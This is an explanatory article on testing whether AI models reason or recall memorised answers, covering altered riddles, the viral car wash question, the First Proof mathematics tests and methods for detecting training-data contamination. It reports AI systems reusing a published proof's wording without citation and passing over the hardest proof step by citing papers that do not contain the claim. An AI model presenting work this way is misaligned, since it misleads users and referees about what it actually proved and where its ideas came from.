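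Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that a model is right to expect a trick, since nearly everything that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that their conclusion still holds, because the models didn't check whether the question needed a trick. The models' failure to check on these riddles doesn't show whether they could have checked, and the sceptic's argument depends on that.

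A model may be able to solve an altered puzzle and still give the memorised answer because the wording is so familiar. The sceptic overlooks this in assuming that a model which had reasoned about the original would have coped with the change. One way to test for the ability is to disguise the altered puzzle, for instance by calling the animals A, B and C. If the model solves the disguised version, the famous wording was hiding its ability. The earlier failure then shows that the model recited an answer on that occasion, but gives no reason to predict that it will do badly on other questions.

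### Reasons to doubt a right answer

Success on an altered puzzle can also mislead, because a memorised method still works after a surface change, as it does with the fox, the hen and the barley. GPT-4o's steady scores on the GSM-Symbolic versions rule out memorised answers, since the answers had changed, but not a memorised method.

Structural changes avoid this problem only while they are new. The boat with three compartments comes from a 2024 paper by Sean Williams and James Huckle, and *ICL Optimized Fragility* reused it a year later. The 2024 paper also contains an altered Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and the contestant should switch to the remaining one. In the altered version, the host offers another door without opening any, so switching makes no difference. A model that gets this right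 today may have worked it out, or it may have learned the altered puzzle along with its answer.

Perez-Cruz and Shin predicted that their bulletin would soon become training text, which would correct the fault it described. Ullman warned that a model could learn any systematic list of variations without learning the principle behind them, and apologised in a footnote for probably "shooting future researchers in the foot".

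### Changes that carry the most evidence

The most informative test changes the puzzle's structure in a way the tester has just made up and not posted anywhere. The change should make the familiar answer plainly wrong, and a friend who has never heard the original should be able to find the right answer fairly easily. If the model gives the right answer and explains it correctly in several new conversations, it has almost certainly not copied a solution to the original. A correct answer is much weaker evidence of this when only the names were changed.

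A wrong answer can suggest why the model failed. If the model says seven crossings when the boat has room for everything, or mentions May when the changed puzzle doesn't, it is probably repeating a memorised solution. An answer of five crossings or an arithmetic mistake could have many causes. The tester should also try the original puzzle, because a model that fails both versions may just be bad at that kind of puzzle.

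The surveyor could test his chatbot this way with his own field. Suppose the chatbot divided the land into three strips, each running back from the road. He could redraw the plan with the road on a different side, so that the old strips would leave two heirs without frontage, and ask again in a new conversation. The old answer would then be wrong, but the general method would still work. That suits his purpose, since he wants to know whether the chatbot can divide other fields. He can check the new areas on paper, as he did the first time.

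## Questions that are new, unpublished or kept secret

An altered version of a famous puzzle keeps some of the original wording, which can lead a model to give the old answer. A user can avoid this by asking a question nobody has asked before. This is the strongest check available at home, because a company can't have collected the answer to a question that didn't exist yet. But the model may search the web, or its training may have included similar questions solved by the same method, and a question doesn't stay new for long once people start to share it.

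### Walk or drive?

On February 15, 2026, a user named Kévin posted on the social network Mastodon that he had asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four told him to walk, although the car has to be at the car wash. According to Jo (2026), *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, the post soon reached Hacker News and drew 943 comments there.

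Four days after the post, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported results from Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. When Opper repeated the question ten times per model, only five models chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, and 33 never chose it. GPT-5 chose it seven times out of ten, close to the 71.5% of people who chose "drive" when a survey firm gave 10,000 of them the same two options.

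These models had almost certainly finished training before Kévin posted the question. A user who tried it that week on Claude Opus 4.6 and got the right answer could rule out that the model had memorised his post.

The models' reasons were less reassuring than their choices. Two models from Perplexity, Sonar and Sonar Pro, chose to drive, arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking would pollute more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten repeats, Sonar made the same argument every time but concluded that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer in one of its wrong answers, mentioning that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the car wash, but it then recommended walking.

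### One model, from 0 to 100 per cent

Jo had noticed that InterviewMate, a program that coaches people for job interviews, answered "drive" when ordinary chatbots answered "walk". The program attaches its own instructions to every question, so Jo tested which of them made the difference. Jo asked one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the question 20 times with each of six sets of instructions, with the distance set at 100 metres.

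| Instructions sent with the question | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus a four-step method | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, method and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

The four-step method, which comes from advice to job applicants, required the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. In all 17 correct answers, the model wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it wrote about getting the person there. The method added no information, but it made the model write down the purpose of the trip before choosing.

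A common complaint about the question is that it leaves out where the car is. In the row with the facts, the model was told that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, but 14 of its 20 answers were still to walk.

A follow-up suggests that the method is fragile. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tried it on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off. The model was right in all 100 attempts with the short instructions. When the method was part of InterviewMate's full instructions, which by then ran to more than 60 lines, the model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another. The full instructions included advice such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer first and reason afterwards. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained why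 the car had to be there.

These are small experiments on one question and two closely related models. They still cast doubt on conclusions drawn from a single try, because every chatbot comes with standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Two people can ask the same model the same new question through different apps and disagree about whether it can reason.

### A right answer from the wrong calculation

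A model that answers "drive" every time may have taken into account that the car must be there, or it may just lean towards driving more than other models do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found a way to tell these apart.

Researchers tested seven models with downloadable weights, so they could read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word before the model had written any reasoning. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability on all six phrasings of the question. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave "drive" the higher probability on all six. A home tester would have stopped there and credited that model with reasoning.

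The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. Walking to a coffee shop makes sense when it is near, and driving when it is far. Distance is irrelevant to the car wash trip, so a model reasoning correctly should favour driving as strongly at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres, but none of the seven did. Their preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way on both trips, and the need to wash the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. The six failing models did not switch to driving until the distance to the car wash reached a point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

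GPT-OSS-120B followed the same pattern from a lower starting point. Li and colleagues score each preference as the logarithm of the odds of walking against driving, so zero means the model is undecided. For coffee 10 metres away this model scored only +0.9, or about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. Washing the car lowered its score by 2.5 on average:

0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of driving.

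A model that starts at +6 and shifts by the same amount ends at +3.5 and answers "walk". GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because its initial bias toward walking was unusually weak. The researchers caution that this describes the pattern in its answers, not its internal workings.

Other results for the same model fit this explanation. In Wunderlich's test, at a distance of 50 metres, it chose driving once in ten attempts. Li and colleagues also wrote a broader set of questions in which something has to be at the destination, and it scored 32% on those, the second-lowest of 14 models. Its performance on the six car wash phrasings was a very poor predictor of these results.

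Users can also make the opposite error and credit a model with too little reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the plain car wash question in all ten of Wunderlich's repeats and all 20 of Jo's, so a sceptic might have concluded that it couldn't answer questions of this type. But in a later test by Li and colleagues, it answered 69% of them correctly.

That later test used pairs of questions, one with an unstated requirement and the other with a small edit that removes it. In the car wash question, for example, the edit might say that the user is going there to buy a gift card, so walking makes sense. A model that reasons about whether the car is needed will change its answer, while one that always gives the cautious answer will still answer "drive". Human raters checked 100 pairs on everyday subjects, and the researchers tested ten models on them in July 2026.

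All ten models made more mistakes by applying a requirement that wasn't there than by missing one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the more cautious option in 100% of trials where the requirement applied and 18% of trials where it didn't. GPT-5.4 chose it in 92% and 31% of trials, and the human raters chose it in 96% and 10% of their judgements.

This is a fair criticism of the usual scoring, but the best models still do well. Subtracting the second percentage from the first gives people about 87 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro 88 and Claude Opus 4.6 82. The human score is also somewhat inflated, because the raters' own judgements decided which questions went into the test. So some models respond to the hidden requirement about as reliably as people do, and a tester can find out which ones by asking about the gift card in a fresh conversation.

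### Whether publicity changed the result

Within weeks the car wash question had spread across the web and was no longer new. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at the company, who told readers not to bother trying it. "It's been learned," she said, though the article reports no test of that claim.

At least one system looked up the answer. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later run of the original question, all six models chose driving. Sonar Pro, which searches the web, cited sources, explained that most AI models fail "this 'car wash test'" and repeated what successful models had said. It did much the same in another run with slightly different wording. Sonar Pro no longer used its argument about calories. Its training cut-off made no difference, because the answer came from pages published after Kévin's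 post.

The evidence is less clear for models that don't cite anything. Publicity can't explain the success of Claude Opus 4.6, which had already passed all ten attempts in the first week. It is a more plausible explanation for GPT-5.4, which gave the right answer in Opper's later run after its predecessor, GPT-5.2, had failed all ten attempts in February. If GPT-5.4 had learned a general lesson about cars and car washes, it should also do well on similar questions that never became famous, but it got only 47% of those right in the July test by Li and colleagues. One asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, and the average model said "drive" 46% of the time.

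That fits a model that had picked up the famous answer and little else, but GPT-5.4's single correct reply could also be luck. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks retested the question in May 2026 with the distance given as 100 feet, and GPT-5.4 failed even with its thinking mode on. Other GPT models failed with thinking off and passed with it on. This partly supports Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, who told the company's magazine that the models that fail are mostly small or have thinking switched off. Li and colleagues used each provider's default setting, so GPT-5.4 might have done better on the tyres with more time.

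Newer models can still fail on tricks of this kind. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests for something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. Numbers and practical details in each request obscure the impossibility. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, pointing out the problem and declining to go along with the request 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time.

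These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed them. The more useful finding is that models that had failed a request could often supply the relevant fact when Wu and colleagues asked about it without the surrounding task. A user who stumps a chatbot with a clever new question may therefore have found an effective distraction rather than a gap in its knowledge.

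### The chocolate bar riddle

The car wash question was new and needed only common sense, but a new riddle can also depend on a fact that thousands of people have written down.

A podcast of lateral-thinking puzzles described a woman who microwaves a chocolate bar once a year, and asked what her job is and why she does this. Less than a week after the episode came out, a listener tried the riddle on several leading models as a test of creative reasoning. The episode was presumably too recent to be in their training data.

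The woman is a physics teacher, and she is measuring the speed of light with her class. A microwave oven contains standing waves, which heat some spots strongly and others hardly at all. If she takes out the turntable so that the bar stays still, the chocolate melts first at the hot spots, which are half a wavelength apart. In a typical oven, which runs at 2.45 gigahertz, the distance between them is about 6.1 cm, so the wavelength is about 12.2 cm. Multiplying wavelength by frequency gives the speed:

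0.122 m × 2,450,000,000 per second ≈ 299 million metres per second.

The true value is just under 300 million.

Teachers have shared this experiment for years. *Chem 13 News* (2018), a magazine for chemistry teachers, published instructions for doing it with a chocolate bar. Teaching notes from FLEET (2024), an Australian physics research centre, list buttered bread as an alternative. The Museum of Science has a video called *Use Chocolate to Calculate the Speed of Light* (2025). A model released in 2026 could have learned about the experiment from many such sources, and one with web search could have found them while answering.

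The riddle may test more than recall, because it doesn't mention light, physics or a school. If someone asked how a teacher might demonstrate the speed of light, the chocolate bar experiment would be easy to look up, but the riddle starts with the chocolate bar and leaves the solver to work out its purpose. A web search for melting a chocolate bar in a microwave brings up recipes. The experiment appears once the searcher adds the word "test", which requires a guess about what the woman is doing. Much research also consists of noticing that a known result answers a question from another area, as OpenAI's model did with the unit distance conjecture.

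Language models, however, are very good at connecting words that appear together. A description of the experiment is likely to contain "microwave", "chocolate bar" and "students" within a few lines of each other, and "once a year" suggests a school calendar. A model that has seen many such descriptions may not need to make a guess like the searcher's.

One correct answer can't show how much of the work the model did. The listener could write more riddles with the same structure, based on less well-known facts. For example, a man boils a red cabbage every autumn, keeps the water and throws the cabbage away. The answer is that he teaches chemistry, and the purple water changes colour in acids and alkalis. A model that solves ten of these is good at working out the purpose of an odd habit, even though somebody has already explained each habit on a website. Solving them doesn't show that the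 model could invent an experiment.

### A theorem newer than the model

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a mathematics paper that came out after the model's training data ended. The paper had two versions, and the second proved a stronger result. Bubeck gave GPT-5 the first version, asked it to improve the result, and compared its answer with what the human mathematicians had proved in the second.

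The paper is about gradient descent, a standard way to find the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. Each step covers a distance proportional to the slope at the current point. The step size, η, sets how far to move for a given slope, and L is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. The paper's question is when, for bowl-shaped functions, each step lowers the function's value by no more than the step before it.

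The first version proved that this always holds for step sizes up to 1/L and showed that it can fail above 1.75/L, leaving the range in between open. The second version closed the gap by proving that the gains diminish steadily up to 1.75/L. GPT-5, working from the first version, correctly proved this for step sizes up to 1.5/L, which covers two-thirds of the gap.

The second version of the paper was online by then, so Bubeck also checked that GPT-5 had not searched the web. The answer is further evidence against copying, because a model that had copied the second version would presumably have given 1.75/L, whereas GPT-5 gave a weaker result that is in neither version.

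The result was new, but the tools were old. A proof of the 1.5/L bound needs only two inequalities about bowl-shaped functions that textbooks on optimisation contain. If d is the difference between the slopes before and after the first step, combining them gives

first drop − second drop ≥ (1.5/L − η) × d²

and the right-hand side can't be negative while η is at most 1.5/L. The same argument applies to every later pair of steps. A student who found this would get credit for reasoning, since anyone can follow the steps and they hold for every function of this kind. Nobody would call it a new method.

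The experiment is limited evidence about GPT-5 in general because of how Bubeck chose it. He is an expert who works for the company that sells the model, and he picked a paper with a clearly marked gap of manageable size. Readers can't tell from one success how GPT-5 would have done on other papers.

### First Proof

First Proof, in which mathematicians test AI on unpublished problems from their own research, deals with that weakness by fixing a set of ten problems in advance. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers tried about 20 questions on the best public models and rejected any for which a model found an earlier answer they hadn't known about. They then published ten questions, posted the encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to try.

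Abouzaid and colleagues let models search the web freely, because mathematicians do and because a search can't find an answer nobody has posted. That protection failed for Martin Hairer's question, because his archived website contained a partial proof.

The best public systems struggled with many of the problems in the organisers' preliminary tests, which allowed one attempt per question. In the informal open trial that followed, participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much human help the systems had received.

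The second batch was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran every test themselves between May 28 and June 1. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems that call publicly available models many times and combine the results. Each system received the ten problems and had 24 hours to return complete proofs with no further help. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the proofs as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written which, and at least two read each proof.

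Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems, counting proofs that were essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. The best single system solved six. On a problem in metric geometry, none made substantial progress.

Problem 2, from discrete geometry, was an unpublished question that could be solved with a published method. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had already published a solution to a similar problem. Three systems solved the new one, all by adapting his earlier proof. Several of the answers followed his wording line by line and reused his special terms, and even his choice of letters as labels, without citing the paper. The organisers write that they would have flagged a submission like this from a human for plagiarism. The systems could download papers during the test, so they may have found his paper then or remembered it from training.

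Yet copying Schwartz's published proof would not have been enough, because it proved a different result and the systems had to adapt it correctly. When the organisers selected problems in April, they gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 up to 30 minutes on each candidate, partly to weed out those that followed from a closely related proof. None of the three solved Problem 2. The same answer involved both retrieval and reasoning, and someone who looked only at the new statement or only at the borrowed phrases would have missed one of them.

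Problem 5, which concerns equations for systems that change partly at random, is much better evidence of originality. One AI solved it with an approach that impressed the referees and differed from the human solution, which had never been public. Specialists had read both proofs. This is strong evidence against retrieval, though even these referees can't have read everything. Home testers can rarely arrange a comparable test. The organisers also found novel arguments in answers to Problems 3 and 9.

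The two batches are an imperfect measure of progress because the problems and the rules changed between them. The second batch allowed human proofs of up to eight pages, up from about five, and the organisers kept only problems that the models in their April trial had failed to solve. Stronger systems solved most of those problems a month later. The organisers planned a third batch for August to October 2026. OpenAI's mass release of proofs that October suggests that the June scores understate what the best systems can do now.

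The referees reported that the systems tended to work through the routine parts of a proof in detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes calling it a standard argument or citing a paper that didn't contain the claim. A non-specialist user who checked only the steps he could follow would therefore have checked the routine parts and missed the step that most needed checking.

### How a secret question gets out

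Typing a secret question into a chatbot gives the company a copy, so before the first batch Abouzaid and colleagues switched off the option that lets companies train on their chats. They noted that Google would still keep the text for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. As they read the terms, OpenAI could keep a chat longer once it had removed the link to the user, and Google could keep a chat for up to three years if its human reviewers had seen it.

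A stored chat may not be used for training, but the risk was enough for the organisers to change their procedure. For the second batch, they asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that promised to store nothing. That promise wasn't available for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so they couldn't include the model in their April trial. They couldn't both keep the problems secret and check beforehand whether the strongest model could solve them easily.

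Questions can also leak through the people who own them. Contributors to the second batch agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. The first First Proof paper points out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a large collection of mostly private mathematics problems, and has access to some of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI may not have trained on them, but outsiders have to take its word for that, which a secret test was supposed to make unnecessary.

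First Proof avoids this by publishing everything once a batch is over, including the model's answers and the referees' reports. This lets anyone check the result, but it makes the problems unusable for later tests. Replacing them is slow. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year. The people on Hacker News who refused to share their favourite prompts can reuse them, but everyone else has to trust their account of the results.

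The surveyor is better off than either group because he can draw another irregular field in a few minutes and check the areas on paper, so it hardly matters if the last one leaks. Before he gives the chatbot the new field, he should turn off web search and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

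## How contamination researchers do it, and how the home-made checks compare

A contamination researcher usually wants to know whether a model learned from a particular test, which may have a thousand questions, whereas the surveyor wants to know about one field. The researcher's methods depend on what the model's maker has released. Searching the training data requires a copy of it. Other methods need only the probability the model gives to each word of a text, and a few need only the model's replies, which are all a chatbot user gets.

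### Searching the training data

The standard method is to look for matching strings of words. A program cuts a test question into every possible run of, say, 13 consecutive words and looks up each run in the training data. Then

overlap = runs found in the data / all runs in the question

Suppose the surveyor had typed, "How can I divide an irregular field among three heirs so that each gets equal area and some road frontage?" This question has 20 words, so it contains eight runs of 13 consecutive words. If a page in the training data starts with the same 15 words and then continues differently ("each gets equal shares"), three of the eight runs match and the overlap is 37.5%.

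Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, calculate overlap the same way but with runs of 50 characters. They call a question clean below 20%, dirty from 80% upwards and suspicious in between. By those thresholds the surveyor's question is suspicious. But if another page contained his whole question with "children" in place of "heirs", the overlap with that page would be zero, because "heirs", the tenth word, is in all eight runs.

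Looking up every run in trillions of words would take far too long without an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that sorts every starting point in the text alphabetically by the words that follow, so a program can find any phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. Xu and colleagues compressed such an index to less than half the size of the text, used it to make 46 terabytes of web pages and other text searchable, and put a search page online that anyone can use.

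They found notable overlap for 12 of the 24 tests they looked up, and most of the affected questions appeared together with the correct answer. Overlap was highest, at up to 40%, for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. This probably overstates the problem, because for reading tests Xu and colleagues looked up the passages instead of the questions. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a model can have been trained on the passages without being trained on the questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives SQuAD as an example of a false positive for this reason.

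A search can also start from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds the parts of a reply that occur word for word in the data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten source documents for each. For one of the models, it searches 3.2 billion documents in about four and a half seconds per reply.

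In one example, the model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, and the tool found a line of the model's working in the training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. Anyone solving such a problem might write that line, so the match is poor evidence that the model copied a solution. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer. A match does prove that a piece of text was in the training data, which no other method can show as directly.

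Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates by comparing embeddings and having a language model judge the closest pairs. Word matching misses nearly all of these duplicates. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar search, in which the developers compared their post-training data with the questions of 30 tests. The 20,671 training samples they removed were about 0.09% of the total but matched 6% of the test questions. They checked the procedure on contamination they had planted themselves, but outsiders can't tell how much real contamination it missed.

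Researchers who can't get the data sometimes do what the surveyor did, but more systematically. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) sent the first 150 characters of each of 513 MMLU questions to a web search service. They flagged a question if the top five results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. The check flagged 13.8% of the questions.

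The fixed rule makes the result repeatable and lets them compare subjects, but they acknowledge that it gives them no more access to the training data. They also estimate that contamination raised the models' scores by about four percentage points. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4.

### Guessing from word probabilities

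Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Most versions use the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, which tend to be higher for text it was trained on.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a popular version called Min-K% Prob. It relies on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words the model finds very unlikely. The method ignores all but the least likely words, usually the bottom 20%:

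score = average of log(probability) over the least likely 20% of words

Take the sentence "The farmer gave the northern strip to his youngest niece." It has ten words, so only two count, perhaps "northern" and "niece". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the natural logarithms are −2.3 and −1.6 and the score is about −2.0. If it gives them 0.01 and 0.002, the score is about −5.4. A researcher using a threshold of −3 would guess that the model had seen the sentence in the first case but not in the second.

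Researchers grade such methods by AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen text from the training data higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, better than the earlier methods Shi and colleagues compared it with.

Their comparison had a flaw, though. The texts from the training data were old Wikipedia pages about events, and the unseen texts were pages created after the start of 2023, so someone could sort many of them correctly just by noticing what they were about. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which "blind" guesses, made without consulting the model, did far better than published methods on the same material.

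In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut by matching seen and unseen texts for vocabulary, and where possible for date and quality, until a program that looked only at the words could tell them apart no better than chance. They then tried 18 methods on OLMo 2 models of four sizes. Two methods tied for the highest AUC, 0.68. One of them was among the simplest, and compares the model's probabilities with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.66. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups again, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42, so a published score may mostly reflect how researchers picked the texts.

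An AUC of 0.68 means that the method wrongly ranks an unseen text above a seen one in about a third of pairs, which is too often to establish whether a model has seen a particular question. The typical false positive, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), is an unseen text made up of common words, because the model gives none of them a low probability. False negatives are common for short texts, and most test questions are short. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that the distinction between seen and unseen is itself unclear, since an unseen text may overlap heavily with the training data, while a reworded copy of a seen text no longer matches it.

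Pooling weak evidence from many questions should help, and several methods do this. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of them on models with up to 27 billion parameters. The methods were right in 201 of the 335 trials where the researchers knew the correct answer, or 60%, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin.

One of the three methods compares a suspect set of questions with a similar set that the model is known not to have seen. It worked well when the two sets were truly alike. But its results also indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on parts of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, although the researchers say the model trained on neither. They suspect the sets differed in style or difficulty. Someone auditing a company's model this way could easily make a false accusation of training on test questions.

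Another method, CoDeC, compares the probability a model gives a test question on its own with the probability it gives the same question when another from that test is placed before it. The added question usually makes an unfamiliar test more predictable, but it helps little if the model has already learned the test. The score is the share of questions whose probability falls, and anything above 0.8 counts as strong contamination. Text that the Pythia models had trained on scored high, but held-back text from the same sources scored almost the same. A high score can therefore suggest that a model has learned a kind of material, but not that it was trained on these particular questions. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such statistics can't yet replace openness about training data.

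### The order of the questions

Test makers usually publish their questions in one file, in an order that means nothing. A model that has never trained on the file has no reason to give that order a higher probability than any other. Oren and colleagues turned this into a test. They join the questions together in the published order, calculate the probability the model gives to the whole text, and repeat the calculation with the questions shuffled. Then

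p = (shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (shuffles + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 1/100. An uncontaminated model would produce such a result only about once in a hundred tests. If 20 are more probable, p is 21/100, which is unremarkable.

A more sensitive version splits the file into 50 blocks and compares the published order of each block with the average of its shuffles. To test it, the researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten sets of test questions. They detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies.

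This is the only method described here with a mathematical guarantee about false positives. The guarantee holds only if the published order of the questions is arbitrary. If they run from easy to hard, or similar ones are grouped together, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. The researchers excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because of such concerns. They also ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature, and correctly found no contamination.

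They then applied the test to four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little sign of contamination. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions, which they treat as borderline because they had run about thirty comparisons.

The method misses reworded questions and copies of the file that list the questions in a different order. A positive result also doesn't show how much training on the file raised the model's score. The surveyor can't use the method, because it depends on the order of several questions and the surveyor has only one.

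### Asking the model to complete a question

Any user can give a model the first half of a test question and ask for the rest. If the question is long and distinctive and the model continues it word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data or found through a web search. Failure to continue it is much weaker evidence that the question is new, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Oren and colleagues make this criticism of two 2023 methods, one of which had GPT-4 judge how close each completion came to the original.

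Reddy M and Karmakar used a variation for multiple-choice tests. They hid one of the wrong answers, told the model which answer was right, and asked it to write the hidden one. In a second task they hid a word of the question. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, exactly reproduced an average of 14% of the hidden answers and 47% of the hidden words. When the researchers also counted partial matches for the answers, they flagged 72.5% of the questions and concluded that the models had memorised the vast majority of them.

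The evidence doesn't support that figure. The study compares its results with blind chance, which it puts at about 5% or less, but a model that has never seen a question can do far better than that. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and a hidden one, anybody who knows a little about Australia might guess that the hidden option is Brisbane or Perth. Missing words are even easier to guess. The right comparison would be with questions too new for the model to have seen, but the study has none. Exact copies of long, odd wrong answers would be much better evidence that the model had seen the questions than the overall rate is.

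One model's results look like a marking error. DeepSeek-R1 got none of the 513 hidden words exactly right, while each of the other five models got at least half. The researchers attribute this to a kind of memory that is spread out and never verbatim. But in another of their experiments, R1 also answered only 29% of ordinary four-option questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get. R1 writes long replies, and the marking program may have failed to find the answers in them.

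### New questions to set against the old

The remaining approach is to leave the training data alone and compare scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the test with Janet's ducks. They called the new test GSM1k and kept it private. If a model does better on the public problems than on the new ones, it has probably gained something from having seen the public ones:

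inflation = score on the public test − score on the new test

This works only if the tests are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

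The worst-affected models scored about eight points lower on GSM1k. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop, but leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude showed hardly any. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost six points but still got more than half of the new problems right, so a sceptic who concluded from the drop that it was only repeating memorised answers would have been wrong about most of its score.

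The leading models may have done so well because they reasoned well enough not to need the public answers, or because their makers cleaned the data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

A third possibility is that the leading models had been trained on so many problems of this type that old and new ones were equally familiar. In the murder-mystery experiment, training on half of a test raised scores on the other half just as much. A comparison like GSM1k detects memory of particular questions, but it would show no inflation from this kind of shallow generalisation, because its new problems were made as similar to the old ones as possible.

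The number of problems matters too. Suppose a model gets 80% of the public problems right. With about 1,200 problems in each test, luck alone could easily produce a gap of three points between the two scores, so a drop of eight points is unlikely to be luck. Few home testers try more than ten problems, and with ten in each test, luck could produce a gap of about 35 points.

Perturbation tests reword or alter public questions, which is an easier way to get new ones. GSM-Symbolic is one such test. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword about 100 MMLU questions, and average accuracy across their six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by nine points. That may be luck, or GPT-4o may have written questions that suited it. Nobody tried the reworded questions on people.

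Researchers can also test a model on questions published after its training cut-off. They sort the problems from, say, a monthly programming contest by date and compare the model's scores before and after the cut-off. If it solves 70% of the earlier problems and 50% of the later ones, it may have memorised solutions to the earlier ones, or the contest may have become harder. Testing a second model with a cut-off six months later helps to separate these explanations. If the second model's score drops six months later than the first's, memorisation is the more likely cause. If both scores drop in the same month, the problems probably changed.

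Testing a model on questions published after its training cut-off requires only the model's replies, but it relies on accurate cut-off dates and fails if the model can search the web. The questions also stop being new as models with later cut-offs come out. LiveBench keeps replacing its questions for that reason, and its title describes the test only as "contamination-limited".

### What further training does to the evidence

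Most of the detection methods predate models trained to write out long reasoning. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models to test whether these methods still work.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and six tests of mathematics and science. They put half the questions from each test into the training material, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and kept the other half out. Training on ordinary material raised the average score from 27% to 38%. Adding the test questions raised it to 47%, so contamination added about nine points.

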